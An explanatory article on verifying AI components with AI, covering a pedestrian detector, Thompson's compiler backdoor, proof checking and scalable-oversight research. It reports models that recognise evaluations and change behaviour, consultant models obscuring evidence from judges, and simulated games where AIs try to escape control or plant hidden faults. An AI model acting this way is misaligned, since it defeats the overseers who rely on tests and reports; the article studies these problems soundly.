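# Using AI to verify AI components: what it can and cannot establish

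## What verifying an AI component means

Verification, in engineering, means checking that a system does what its specification requires. Engineers review designs, run tests and sometimes prove theorems, using methods developed for systems that people wrote line by line and others could read. An AI component is a part of a larger system. Its developers instead produce its behaviour by training it on data, and nobody writes down the rules it follows. Developers have recently begun to use AI for verification too. An AI verifier is an AI system that helps with this work by drafting requirements, inventing tests, judging outputs or searching for proofs. It may be as fallible as the component it checks, which raises the question of who or what should check the verifier.

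The pedestrian-detection network in SMIRK, an emergency braking system for country roads, is a convenient example because Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published it with its requirements, test results and safety argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against putting it in a real vehicle. When the radar reports an object that the car would hit in under four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image (752 by 480 pixels) to the network, which draws a box around any pedestrian and gives a confidence score. A second network then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

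A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Its nodes are arranged in layers, and each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. In the most common form of training, developers feed in examples with known answers, and an optimisation algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to those answers. SMIRK's detector has 191 layers and about 7.5 million adjustable numbers. A language model is also a neural network, usually a far larger one. Its developers train it on vast amounts of text and program code, typically to predict what comes next. Requirements, test scripts, verdicts and proofs are all text, so a language model can produce any of them. In computer chip design, language models may have to interpret specifications, generate tests and reason about why a check failed, according to *A Survey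 on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026).

### Faults, failures and specifications

A failure is an event, such as a car not braking and hitting someone. A fault is the flaw that leads to it. In ordinary software the fault may be one wrong line, but in a neural network it is more likely a pattern across thousands of weights that nobody can locate. A fault is a real defect if it makes the component violate a genuine requirement on an input that can occur in use. Researchers also plant faults on purpose, called seeded defects, to measure how often a verifier finds them.

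Failures are much easier to observe than faults. In tests described in its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, drove three 2023 car models towards a dummy that crossed their path, and varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in 84% and 88% of the runs, according to the institute's figures as reported in Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*. Neither car slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs. The Subaru Forester avoided a collision in all but one trial. These results show that the cars failed as whole systems, but not whether the fault lies in the camera, the recognition software or the braking logic.

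Even a component without faults of this kind may do harm, if the specification asked for the wrong thing. Engineers therefore separate verification (does the component meet the specification?) from validation (is the specification right?). Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, put the distinction in symbols. They write about software that AI agents produce, but the scheme carries over to trained components. Let R be what the people concerned need, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the surroundings, and P the program. Development has succeeded when

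P ⊨ S and S ∧ W ⊨ R,

that is, when the program satisfies the specification, and the specification together with the assumptions guarantees the need. Verification addresses the left-hand statement. It can succeed completely while the right-hand one is false.

SMIRK's specification requires the network to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93% and to miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres. Borg and colleagues report that the system met every requirement. But the specification covers only upright people, so a verifier could correctly pass a detector that never recognised anyone sitting or lying on the road. In two of the 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, the car hit the person but still met the requirement to begin emergency braking when a collision was imminent, because SMIRK began braking when the car was already too close to stop.

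In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A verifier that compared the software with that design would have had no requirement about jaywalkers to check.

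Safety documents differ in what they mean by "verification" and "validation". Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021), in *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, adopt a definition of validation as finding out whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", which is close to what others call verification. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, on which SMIRK's developers drew, uses verification for checks on known hazardous scenarios and validation for the search for unknown ones. Policy writers use "verifiable" even more loosely. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) call a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and if evidence and argument can affect how likely it is to be true, whereas formal verification seeks a mathematical proof under stated assumptions.

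### Oracles, verdicts and soundness

Every test needs an input and an oracle, which decides whether the resulting behaviour is right. SMIRK's developers had an unusually good oracle because the simulator stores every pedestrian's position to the pixel. Their test program compares the network's bounding box with the true one, divides the area the two share by the total area they cover, and accepts a result of 0.5 or more.

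Even this oracle can misjudge distant objects. A child almost 80 metres away occupies only a few pixels, the two boxes overlap poorly, and the program records a false positive, although braking for that child would be right. In the independent test, the detector alone produced 330 false positives within 80 metres. Roughly half were children, and the rest were pyramids, which the developers used as stand-ins for harmless objects. On a real road, no simulator supplies the correct answer, so a person or another AI system has to label each image.

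Both the detector and the verifier can make errors, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. The detector errs when it misses a pedestrian or causes braking for a traffic cone. The verifier errs when it reaches the wrong verdict on the detector. A false pass is a verdict of "correct" on a component that has the defect being checked for, and a false alarm is a verdict of "defective" on a correct component.

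A verifier is sound if it never gives a false pass relative to the specification. It is complete if it never gives a false alarm; many authors also require that it always reach a verdict. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, writes the goal for a neural network f with inputs from a region D as

∀x ∈ D. y = f(x) ⇒ φ(x, y),

meaning that for every input x in the region, the output y has the required property φ. A finite run of tests samples D and so is not sound, unless the tests happen to exhaust it. Neural-network verifiers, which are conventional programs with nothing learned in them, try to prove the statement for the whole region at once. Some of them calculate with a deliberate overestimate of the outputs the network can produce. That keeps them sound, at the price of sometimes failing to prove a property that holds.

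The words "relative to the specification" carry a good deal of weight. The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, which in Goodloe's notation reads

∀x. ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀).

The formula requires the network N to classify an image x the same way as a given image x₀ whenever the two differ by no more than a small amount δ. For the pedestrian detector, this rules out the case in which slightly altering a few pixels makes the network miss a person it had detected. The formula does not require the classification of x₀ to be correct, so a network that misses the pedestrian in the original image and in every slightly altered copy also satisfies it.

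No single verdict is enough to clear a car for the road, so developers of critical systems gather their evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The assurance case for SMIRK follows a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 items, including the requirements, the data, the test logs and the arguments that connect them. Engineers from a company that had not helped build the model led its final tests, using images that were not used in training.

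### Why the usual methods fall short

Civil aviation is an example of verification that works. Goodloe, a researcher at NASA, describes how engineers refine requirements into a functional specification and the specification into code, and must be able to trace each step back to the requirements. For the most critical software, tests must produce every possible outcome of each decision in the code and of each condition within a decision. All of this depends on what he calls an actionable specification, one precise enough to deduce which behaviour is wrong.

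Perception has no such specification. Goodloe asks what would specify a hummingbird, apart from many gigabytes of pictures, and the same question applies to pedestrians. The 93% figure in SMIRK's requirements sets how often the network must be right, but not what the right answer is for a new image. The detector also has no design to review in the ordinary sense, because it contains 7.5 million numbers, none of which stands for "pedestrian".

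That leaves testing, but the number of possible inputs is enormous. Even in greyscale, with 256 levels per pixel, the number of possible 752-by-480 images has about 869,000 digits. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera will ever record, so the figure overstates the problem, but nobody can count the street scenes among them. The developers of SMIRK limited the problem to clear daytime weather, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They split six features of an encounter, such as distance, speed and crossing angle, into a few ranges each, which gave 2,430 combinations. From these they chose 25 so that every pair of values occurred at least once. They also ran copies with the numbers shifted at random by up to 10%. This is a sensible way to reduce the number of tests, but it can miss a failure that needs three particular values together.

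Measures of thoroughness from ordinary software help little with neural networks. Testers can choose inputs that activate every node, but Goodloe considers such coverage easy to reach and not very meaningful. The tests need to include the conditions that cause problems, and routine test setups can be misleading. IIHS dresses its dummies in black shirts and blue pants for its standard test, and the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating for night-time performance under that test.

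Researchers disagree about how much assurance remains possible. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the sceptical position that the accuracy of a learned perception system cannot be strongly assured, and that engineers should put a simpler, assured guard around the system. Goodloe is more hopeful where an actionable specification exists, as it does for aircraft collision avoidance.

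### What an AI verifier can contribute

AI can do at least six jobs for another AI component. They differ in what they leave behind for somebody else to examine.

| Job | For the pedestrian detector | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Design it | Propose a network or a training set | Nothing yet: the design is the thing that needs verifying |
| Write its requirements | Draft a rule about people lying on the road | The wording; whether the rule is the right one remains a human judgement |
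| Generate its tests | Produce a scene with a running child at dusk | The result, by running the scene again, given a trustworthy oracle |
| Judge its outputs | Look at an image and a box and declare the box correct | Only the verdict, unless the true answer is available |
| Find proofs about it | Search for a proof that small pixel changes never hide a person | Every step, with a simple checking program |
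| Watch it at run time | Reject camera images unlike the training data | The alarm rate on labelled images, but not the alarm on a new one |

Proofs and failing tests are stronger evidence than passing tests. A proof that a simpler program can check is a certificate, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. A reproducible counterexample can also be checked independently. In Sion and April's scheme, the verifier gives the builder the input, the observed behaviour and the guarantee it violates, and anyone can run the test again. The expected behaviour can still be wrong if the verifier misread the specification. Sion and April call this a false oracle, and it was rare in their experiments but did occur. Rerunning passing tests confirms that the component passed them, but doesn't show whether the tests were any good.

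When a language model looks at an output and calls it correct, its verdict is an opinion. That opinion may be well informed and come with explanations, but an outsider who doubts it can only form another opinion. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a trade-off between language models, which can judge almost anything but are prone to error, and executable checks, which are reliable but limited in what they can express. Its method has a language model write short Python programs that judge the outputs, so other people can at least read and rerun the checks.

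An AI verifier's judgments can still be useful if someone measures how accurate they are. SMIRK's second network, which detects unfamiliar images, is a small AI verifier that operates while the system runs. On the verification images, it cut false positives per image within 80 metres from 0.21% to 0.015%. Without it, the detector would have exceeded its 0.1% limit. It also raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, because it sometimes rejected real people. The developers accepted this increase because 3.2% was still under the permitted 7%. They could measure it only because the simulator supplied the true answers.

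Whether AI verification makes a component more dependable thus depends partly on whether the verifier finds real defects. Experiments can settle this by counting confirmed failures and recovered seeded defects. It also depends on what a reader can conclude when the verifier finds nothing, which is harder to establish. A clean report on the pedestrian detector could mean that the detector is good or that the verifier missed a defect. To tell which, one needs to know how often the verifier passes a component that has such a defect, and a list of the defects it has found doesn't give that rate.

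## The regress of trusting the verifier

If developers use a second AI system to find out how often the verifier passes a defective detector, the same doubt applies to the second system. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI models that write, defend and attack software, asks the obvious question: who verifies the verifier? Ancient Greek sceptics had a general version of it. Any standard for telling true from false, they argued, needs a further standard to show that it is the right one. For AI verification the argument runs like this:

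1. A pass counts only as far as the verifier is reliable.
2. The verifier is itself an AI component, and nobody has established its reliability.
3. Only another verifier of the same kind can establish it.
4. Therefore the second verifier needs a third, the third needs a fourth, and no pass ever counts.

### Testing the premises

The first premise holds for opinions, such as a language model's verdict that a box is correct, but not for certificates, such as proofs. An AI system's reliability affects how often it finds a proof, but not whether the proof is valid.

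"Reliable" also needs a more precise definition. Suppose that 95 of every 100 versions of the detector have no defect. A verifier that passes every version is then right 95% of the time, but its passes carry no information. A verifier should be judged by how much less often it passes a defective version than a correct one.

The second premise is often true of language models. Ghanem describes an experiment by Ullah and colleagues in which eight models judged whether code contained security flaws. Trivial renaming changed the answers of GPT-4, a 2023 model, in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed them in about one in four. Newer models may do better, but somebody has to measure that too. The premise isn't true of neural-network verifiers or proof-checking programs, which can also check AI components but contain nothing learned.

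The third premise is the weakest, because a verifier can be checked against known facts instead of another verifier. Melting ice, for example, is enough to test a thermometer at the freezing point. The simulator's record provided this kind of check for SMIRK's second network. Seeded defects also provide one, since whoever plants a fault knows that it is there.

Measuring a verifier against known cases is reliable only if the known answers are right. In *Pramāṇa*, Kadaboina (2026) ran a pilot study in which groups of language models reviewed solutions to 100 programming problems. The same group's false-positive rate differed by roughly 40 percentage points between two collections of problems. One likely reason is that the reference solutions differed in quality. If a reference solution contains a mistake, a reviewer that correctly objects to it is recorded as giving a false positive. Kadaboina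 calls this a measurement regress, but could not rule out that the reviewers' instructions suited one collection better than the other.

The known cases also have to resemble the real ones, and the verifier has to behave the same way on both. The second condition can no longer be safely assumed. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some advanced AI systems can now recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour in response. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it did not regard its own results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment. An AI verifier built on such a model might do better on planted defects than in everyday use.

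Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a verifier of unknown reliability may still be partly reliable. If there is good reason to think that it catches at least half of the defects of some kind and rarely objects to correct components, then a pass cuts the odds of such a defect by about half or more. That is useful, but it means accepting estimates instead of certainty, and halving the odds falls far short of what regulators demand of dangerous machinery.

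### Thompson's compiler

Engineers can try to stop the regress by ending the chain of checks with a simple tool that isn't a trained model. Ghanem argues that conventional tools supply the independence that AI models checking one another lack, but have limited coverage. A program that scans code for memory errors won't catch a wrong business rule. The proof that the seL4 operating-system kernel meets its specification also depends on assumptions about the hardware and the compiler, which translates source code into a program the machine can run.

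Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explains in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), why we can't take a compiler's trustworthiness for granted. He builds an attack through the compiler in three stages, starting with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material, which the copy will also include.

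The next stage works because programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles. Thompson's example is adding the symbol "\v", which stands for a vertical tab, to a C compiler. The programmer first writes the tab's code number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. After that, the source can define "\v" as "\v". The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but the executable contains it and passes it on each time it compiles a new version of itself.

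Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added another alteration that recognised when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both alterations into the result. He compiled this version once, then restored the original source. From then on, compiling the original source with the corrupted compiler produced another corrupted compiler, which still added the password to the login program. Even a perfect reviewer could have read every line of both programs' source without finding anything.

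Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could equally have attacked other programs that handle programs, or even a processor's microcode. Schneier's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* reports that the victims of Thompson's demonstration looked beyond the source code and examined the executables with a disassembler, a tool that displays machine instructions in readable form. They still noticed nothing because the disassembler came from the system under suspicion, and the compiler had rigged it too.

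A bug ended the attack. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* relays Thompson's recollection that the corrupted compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself. Thompson's colleagues noticed the growth and played with the compiler until they broke the self-copying part. He isn't sure they ever understood what they had found.

### Checking one compiler with another

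David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) develops a defence from a short suggestion by the programmer Henry Spencer. The method tests whether a compiler's executable corresponds to its source. It is easiest to follow when the suspect executable, A, was supposedly produced by compiling the source, s, with an earlier build from the same source.

The tester takes an unrelated compiler, T, and uses it to compile s. The result is a new executable, which will look quite different from A, since two compilers rarely choose the same machine instructions. But it should behave as s prescribes. The tester then runs this new executable to compile s a second time. Writing c(s, X) for the result of compiling s with compiler X, the tester asks whether

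c(s, c(s, T)) = A,

bit for bit. If A is honest, both sides come from compiling the same source with programs that behave in the same way, so they should be identical. If A carries hidden alterations and T does not reproduce them, the two sides differ.

Wheeler used an automatic theorem prover to prove that a match establishes the correspondence under stated assumptions, and he had a separate program check the proof. T must compile s correctly and must not contain anything that corrupts this particular compilation. The compiler that s describes must be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. The tester also has to trust the comparison program and the machines everything runs on.

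T, the compiler used to check compiler A, need not be fast or generally good, and it may even be malicious in ways that don't affect the check. Wheeler gives two reasons to keep using A rather than switch to T. T may be unsuitable for everyday work, and switching would only move the trust from one compiler to another. If T is used to check A, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers, which is hard to prepare for because the defender can choose T after the attack has taken place.

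Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate attack. GNU Mes is a compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building a whole operating system from source. Its developers later produced identical executables on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three set-ups shared so many components.

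This is a real case of tools that support each other although nobody fully trusts either. It works because two executables of that size are very unlikely to match in every bit unless the explanation is innocent. When two language models both call a bounding box correct, they agree only on a single yes or no. Random answers would agree half the time, and models trained on similar data may share their mistakes.

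Wheeler answers a similar objection, based on an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to one specification often failed on the same inputs. He replies that his method looks for a deliberate, self-copying alteration, which two groups of programmers are very unlikely to create by accident, and that only one input matters, the compiler's source. He concedes that his method will not detect an error if two compilers unintentionally make the same one when compiling that source.

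A match also leaves the source itself unexamined. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled, and Wheeler says his method would not typically detect this. The method lets people read source code with confidence that the executable does what the source describes. A neural network has no source in this sense. If a second team repeated the training and obtained exactly the same weights, this would show where the weights came from, but nobody could tell by reading the training program whether the detector recognises a person lying on the road. Exact repetition can also be hard to achieve. Kadaboina points out that language models that companies run as online services don't produce identical outputs even with the randomness turned off.

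The most general objection is that every verifier depends on something else that must be trusted. Evron (2009), in a mailing-list exchange with Wheeler about the dissertation, remarked that the chain of trust could go on forever, beyond the compiler, until one takes something on blind faith. Wheeler began his reply by saying that one can reasonably stretch the word "compiler" to include many of the other components. That makes the method more widely applicable, but it doesn't remove the need for trust. Unlike the sceptic's infinite series of verifiers, however, a real computer has a finite number of parts, so the chain does end somewhere, and one can list what lies at the end and test some of it by other means.

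### What logic rules out

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a large class of formal systems cannot prove their own soundness, so a verifier based on one of them cannot end the regress by proving itself sound. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Under the second incompleteness theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states it, a consistent formal system that can express a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A sound system, whose theorems are all true, can't contradict itself, so a proof of soundness would yield a proof of consistency, which the theorem rules out.

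Löb's theorem, which the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* treats alongside Gödel's, is more specific. Let T be a system of this kind, and write □P for "T proves P". The theorem says:

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The formula □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this formula only when T also proves P. Gödel's result follows if P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. The formula then means that T does not prove 0 = 1, in other words, that T is consistent. If T proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent.

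The regress takes an exact form when one verifier has to approve another. Suppose that one AI system accepts only what it can prove in a theory T, and has to decide whether to rely on a second system that does the same. The natural reason to rely on it would be that whatever T proves is true, but the first system cannot prove that in T. A stronger theory may prove that T is sound, but then the soundness of the stronger theory is in question.

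The practical loss is smaller than it sounds. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent, so even if T could prove its own consistency, the proof would give no reason to trust T. Gödel's and Löb's theorems also don't rule out ordinary proofs. T may well prove that a particular network never changes its answer within a particular region, and a small program can check each step of that proof without any theorem about T as a whole. Anyone who uses the result still has to assume that T is consistent, but for standard mathematics that is a modest assumption compared with assuming that a language model is reliable.

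Rice's theorem (1953) covers any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, suppose a verifier V could always tell whether a program ever outputs "brake". Given any program Q, one could write a new program that runs Q, discards its output, and then outputs "brake". The new program outputs "brake" only if Q stops running, so V could be used to decide whether Q stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for all programs, so V cannot exist.

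The words "for every program" limit what we can conclude. A verifier may still work on many programs, either giving no answer for the rest or raising some false alarms. Checking a single output is also often easy. For example, SMIRK's test program compares one box with the pedestrian's recorded position.

Rice's theorem does not apply to a fixed finite network such as the pedestrian detector either. The detector performs a set number of calculations on an image and stops, and there are finitely many images of 752 by 480 pixels. Trying them all would settle any question about its outputs, so such questions are decidable, though there are far too many images to try in practice. There are faster methods. In one common kind of network, each node either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once a verifier has fixed which nodes do which, the rest is a linear arithmetic problem that computers can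 solve. With n nodes there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, which is why large networks are so hard to verify. Rice's theorem becomes relevant again when a language model writes programs and runs them, since no general method can decide what those programs will do.

### Letting weaker systems oversee stronger ones

So far, the verifier could be at least as capable as the component. Developers also worry about components that are better at the task than anyone who checks them. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and many of their proposals accept that the overseer is weaker and try to make its job easier.

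In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. The hope is that judging a dispute is easier than answering the question, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts this with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. In experiments between 2023 and 2024, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In the experiments with people, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. An engineer who asks a single language model to explain its verdict on a component is in a similar position to these judges.

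Debate changes the first premise of the regress. The judge no longer has to be reliable at the task, but must be reliable at assessing arguments about it. The debaters might also cooperate to mislead the judge, or one of them might present a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis of when a recursive form of debate remains sound despite such obfuscated arguments. However, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with little testing at scale.

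In nested oversight, people check a modest AI system until they trust it, then use it to check a somewhat stronger one, which is used to check the next, and so on. The chain starts from human judgement, so the regress is not infinite, but each step can weaken the grounds for trust.

Suppose each step preserves trust with probability 0.95, given that all earlier steps succeeded. The probability that trust survives ten steps is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and after fourteen steps it is below one half. To keep the overall probability at 0.95 over ten steps, each step would need a probability of about 0.995.

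The condition "given that all the earlier steps succeeded" matters because, if 0.95 is only each step's overall success rate, the chain's reliability depends on how the failures overlap. The whole chain would hold 95% of the time if all ten steps failed in the same 5% of cases, but only half the time if no two steps ever failed together. Shared failures therefore make a chain more reliable, but they weaken a set of verifiers that all check the same component, because the second verifier is meant to catch what the first one misses.

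A fixed 0.95 also leaves out that a step can be large or small. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the success of a step depends on the gap in ability between the two systems. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it, and gave each model a separate Elo score for each role. Elo scores come from chess. If the Guard has score G and the Houdini has score H, the Guard's chance of winning is

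p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard with the same score as its opponent has a one in two chance of winning, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. The researchers then fitted lines relating these scores to a model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The probability that a nested chain succeeds is the product of the Guard's chances of winning at each step.

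To illustrate the formula with made-up numbers, suppose that both roles improve at the same rate, that a Guard has a 300-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and that the target system is 600 points above the first Guard. With a single step, the Guard is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With two steps of 300 points, each contest is even, and the Guards win both 25% of the time. With three steps of 200 points, each Guard has a 64% chance, which gives 26% overall. Four steps of 150 points lower the overall chance to 24%. Each smaller step is more likely to succeed, but every step must succeed, so beyond some number, adding steps lowers the overall chance. When the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, Engels and colleagues found that a single step appears to be best.

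They applied the same calculation to four games, for a target system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success of the best chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
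| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's apparent success, at 51.7%, is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks sides at random is right half the time. Debate's single-step results were more encouraging. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, the closest of the four to verifying a component, extra capability helped the attackers more than the Guards. This was because stronger attackers were more likely to write a fault that worked, not because they hid their faults better.

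Nobody ran these chains from end to end. The percentages are extrapolated from lines fitted to single games. The 10.0% seems to depend heavily on that extrapolation, because in the games actually played, even the strongest attackers did not win much more than half the time against the weakest Guards. The models were also playing assigned roles, and many of the planted faults would have been obvious to a person. Engels and colleagues acknowledge such limits, and add that the steps in a real chain may depend on each other. Even so, the estimates fall far short of the standards they quote from other industries, such as the US limit for nuclear reactors of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation.

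More recent reviews do not report that anyone has closed this gap. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls it premature to rank methods of scalable oversight for AI systems in practical use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) finds progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. It also identifies no research on how people could oversee the large volumes of code and experiments that AI systems now produce.

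## Evidence that can be checked without trusting its producer

Some kinds of evidence can be checked without an expert overseer. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 1,022,117 takes many attempts by hand, but checking the answer 1,009 × 1,013 takes one multiplication. The check is the same whether the answer came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess.

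Reproducible counterexamples and certificates for AI components can be checked without trusting the AI system that found them. At worst, an unreliable system finds nothing or finds something that fails the check. But a failed search for a proof means little, because the property may be false or the search may have been poor.

### Small checkers

Edinburgh LCF, a 1970s program for developing proofs by computer, introduced a design that many proof assistants still follow. A small part of the program, the kernel, contains the rules of logic, and only the kernel can create theorems. One rule, for example, takes the theorems "A" and "if A then B" and returns the theorem "B". Other parts of the program can search for a proof by any method, but they get a theorem only if the kernel applies its rules.

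In Lean, a newer proof assistant, programs called tactics search for a proof and write it in a formal language, and the kernel then checks it. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it shouldn't be able to get an invalid one accepted. Users of Rocq, formerly called Coq, make the same point about their system in *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct*, but add that a tactic must not corrupt the computer's memory. A language model that writes Lean proofs is like a tactic, because the kernel checks its output too.

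Since the finished proof is a file, anyone can write another program to check it. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, lists 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, and runs them on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. In the round under way in November 2026, Lean's official kernel classified all the proofs correctly, while nine other checkers accepted at least one invalid proof.

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s, applies the idea to software from strangers. The producer sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the receiver's safety rules, such as never reading outside its own memory. The receiver's computer checks the proof before running the program. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, extends this to programs that contain a neural network. In her example, a network controls the braking of a car that follows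 another car, and the safety argument has three parts:

1. A neural-network verifier proves that the network brakes hard enough under a stated condition.
2. A second proof covers the conversion between sensor readings and the scaled numbers the network works with.
3. A theorem prover shows, from the equations of motion, that a car braking that hard will not hit the one in front.

Komendantskaya reports that doing all this in one consistent language has proved difficult. Tools that are good at the first part usually cannot express the third.

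### Learned certificates for controllers

A controller is a component that continually adjusts a machine, as the network does with the car's brakes. Simulations can follow the machine from only a finite number of starting points and for a limited time. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove, without calculating a system's path, that it settles down. The method involves finding a function V that behaves like energy. V is zero at the point of rest, positive everywhere else, and always falls while the system moves.

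Take the system x′ = −x, in which x changes at a rate equal to minus its current value, so that the point of rest is 0. V has to satisfy

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V′(x) · (−x) < 0 for every other x in the region.

The last expression is the slope of V times the speed of x, which is the rate at which V changes as x moves.

A suitable V is hard to guess for complicated systems, so engineers can train a neural network to propose one. They train it to meet the conditions at a sample of points. A solver, a conventional program, then searches the whole region for a point where a condition fails. If it finds one, the engineers add that point to the training data and train again. If the solver proves that no such point exists, the network's V is a certificate.

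Suppose the first candidate is x² − x, and training can change only the number b in x² + bx, which starts at −1. Anyone can confirm by substitution that the candidate isn't positive at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Training on this counterexample might raise b to −0.2. That fixes the failure at 0.5, but the solver then finds another at x = 0.1, where the function equals 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. Every value of b other than zero fails at x = −b/2. With b = 0 the candidate is x², which is positive everywhere except at 0. Its rate of change along the motion is 2x · (−x) = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at 0. Together, these two facts prove that x approaches 0 from any starting point.

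Training adjusts b in small steps, so b may approach zero without reaching it. One remedy is to drop the conditions in a small zone around the point of rest. If they have to hold only where the absolute value of x is between 0.1 and 1, any b between −0.1 and 0.1 passes. The certificate then proves only that a system starting in that region comes within 0.1 of rest.

A barrier function shows that a system never enters a dangerous region. In a simple version, it is positive at the start, not positive anywhere in the danger zone, and never falls as the system moves. Komendantskaya's car has one, although she doesn't present it in these terms. Let p be the gap between the cars, c the speed at which it is closing, and B the braking rate that the network must at least command. The function is

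h = p − c²/(2B),

the gap minus the distance needed to stop closing. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, that distance is 40 metres, so a 50-metre gap gives h = 10. If the car actually brakes at a rate b, the gap shrinks at rate c and the closing speed falls at rate b. The margin h therefore changes at the rate

h′ = −c + cb/B = c(b/B − 1),

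which is never negative as long as b is at least B and the gap is still closing. The gap is always at least as large as h, so it cannot reach zero. The neural-network verifier only has to prove that the network commands a braking rate of at least B whenever h is positive. This is a toy example, since the car would brake even when the other car was far ahead.

Anyone can test a counterexample that the solver finds, but they have to trust its answer that none exists unless it also supplies a proof. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how one misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a popular solver, could invalidate proofs about cryptographic programs. Some neural-network verifiers now produce proofs that a smaller program can check.

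### Proofs written by AI systems

The largest trial of AI search with independent checking has been in mathematics. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. The company acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that answers to such problems are hard to verify without expert review. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing open problems, with Lean proofs of all ten. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean.

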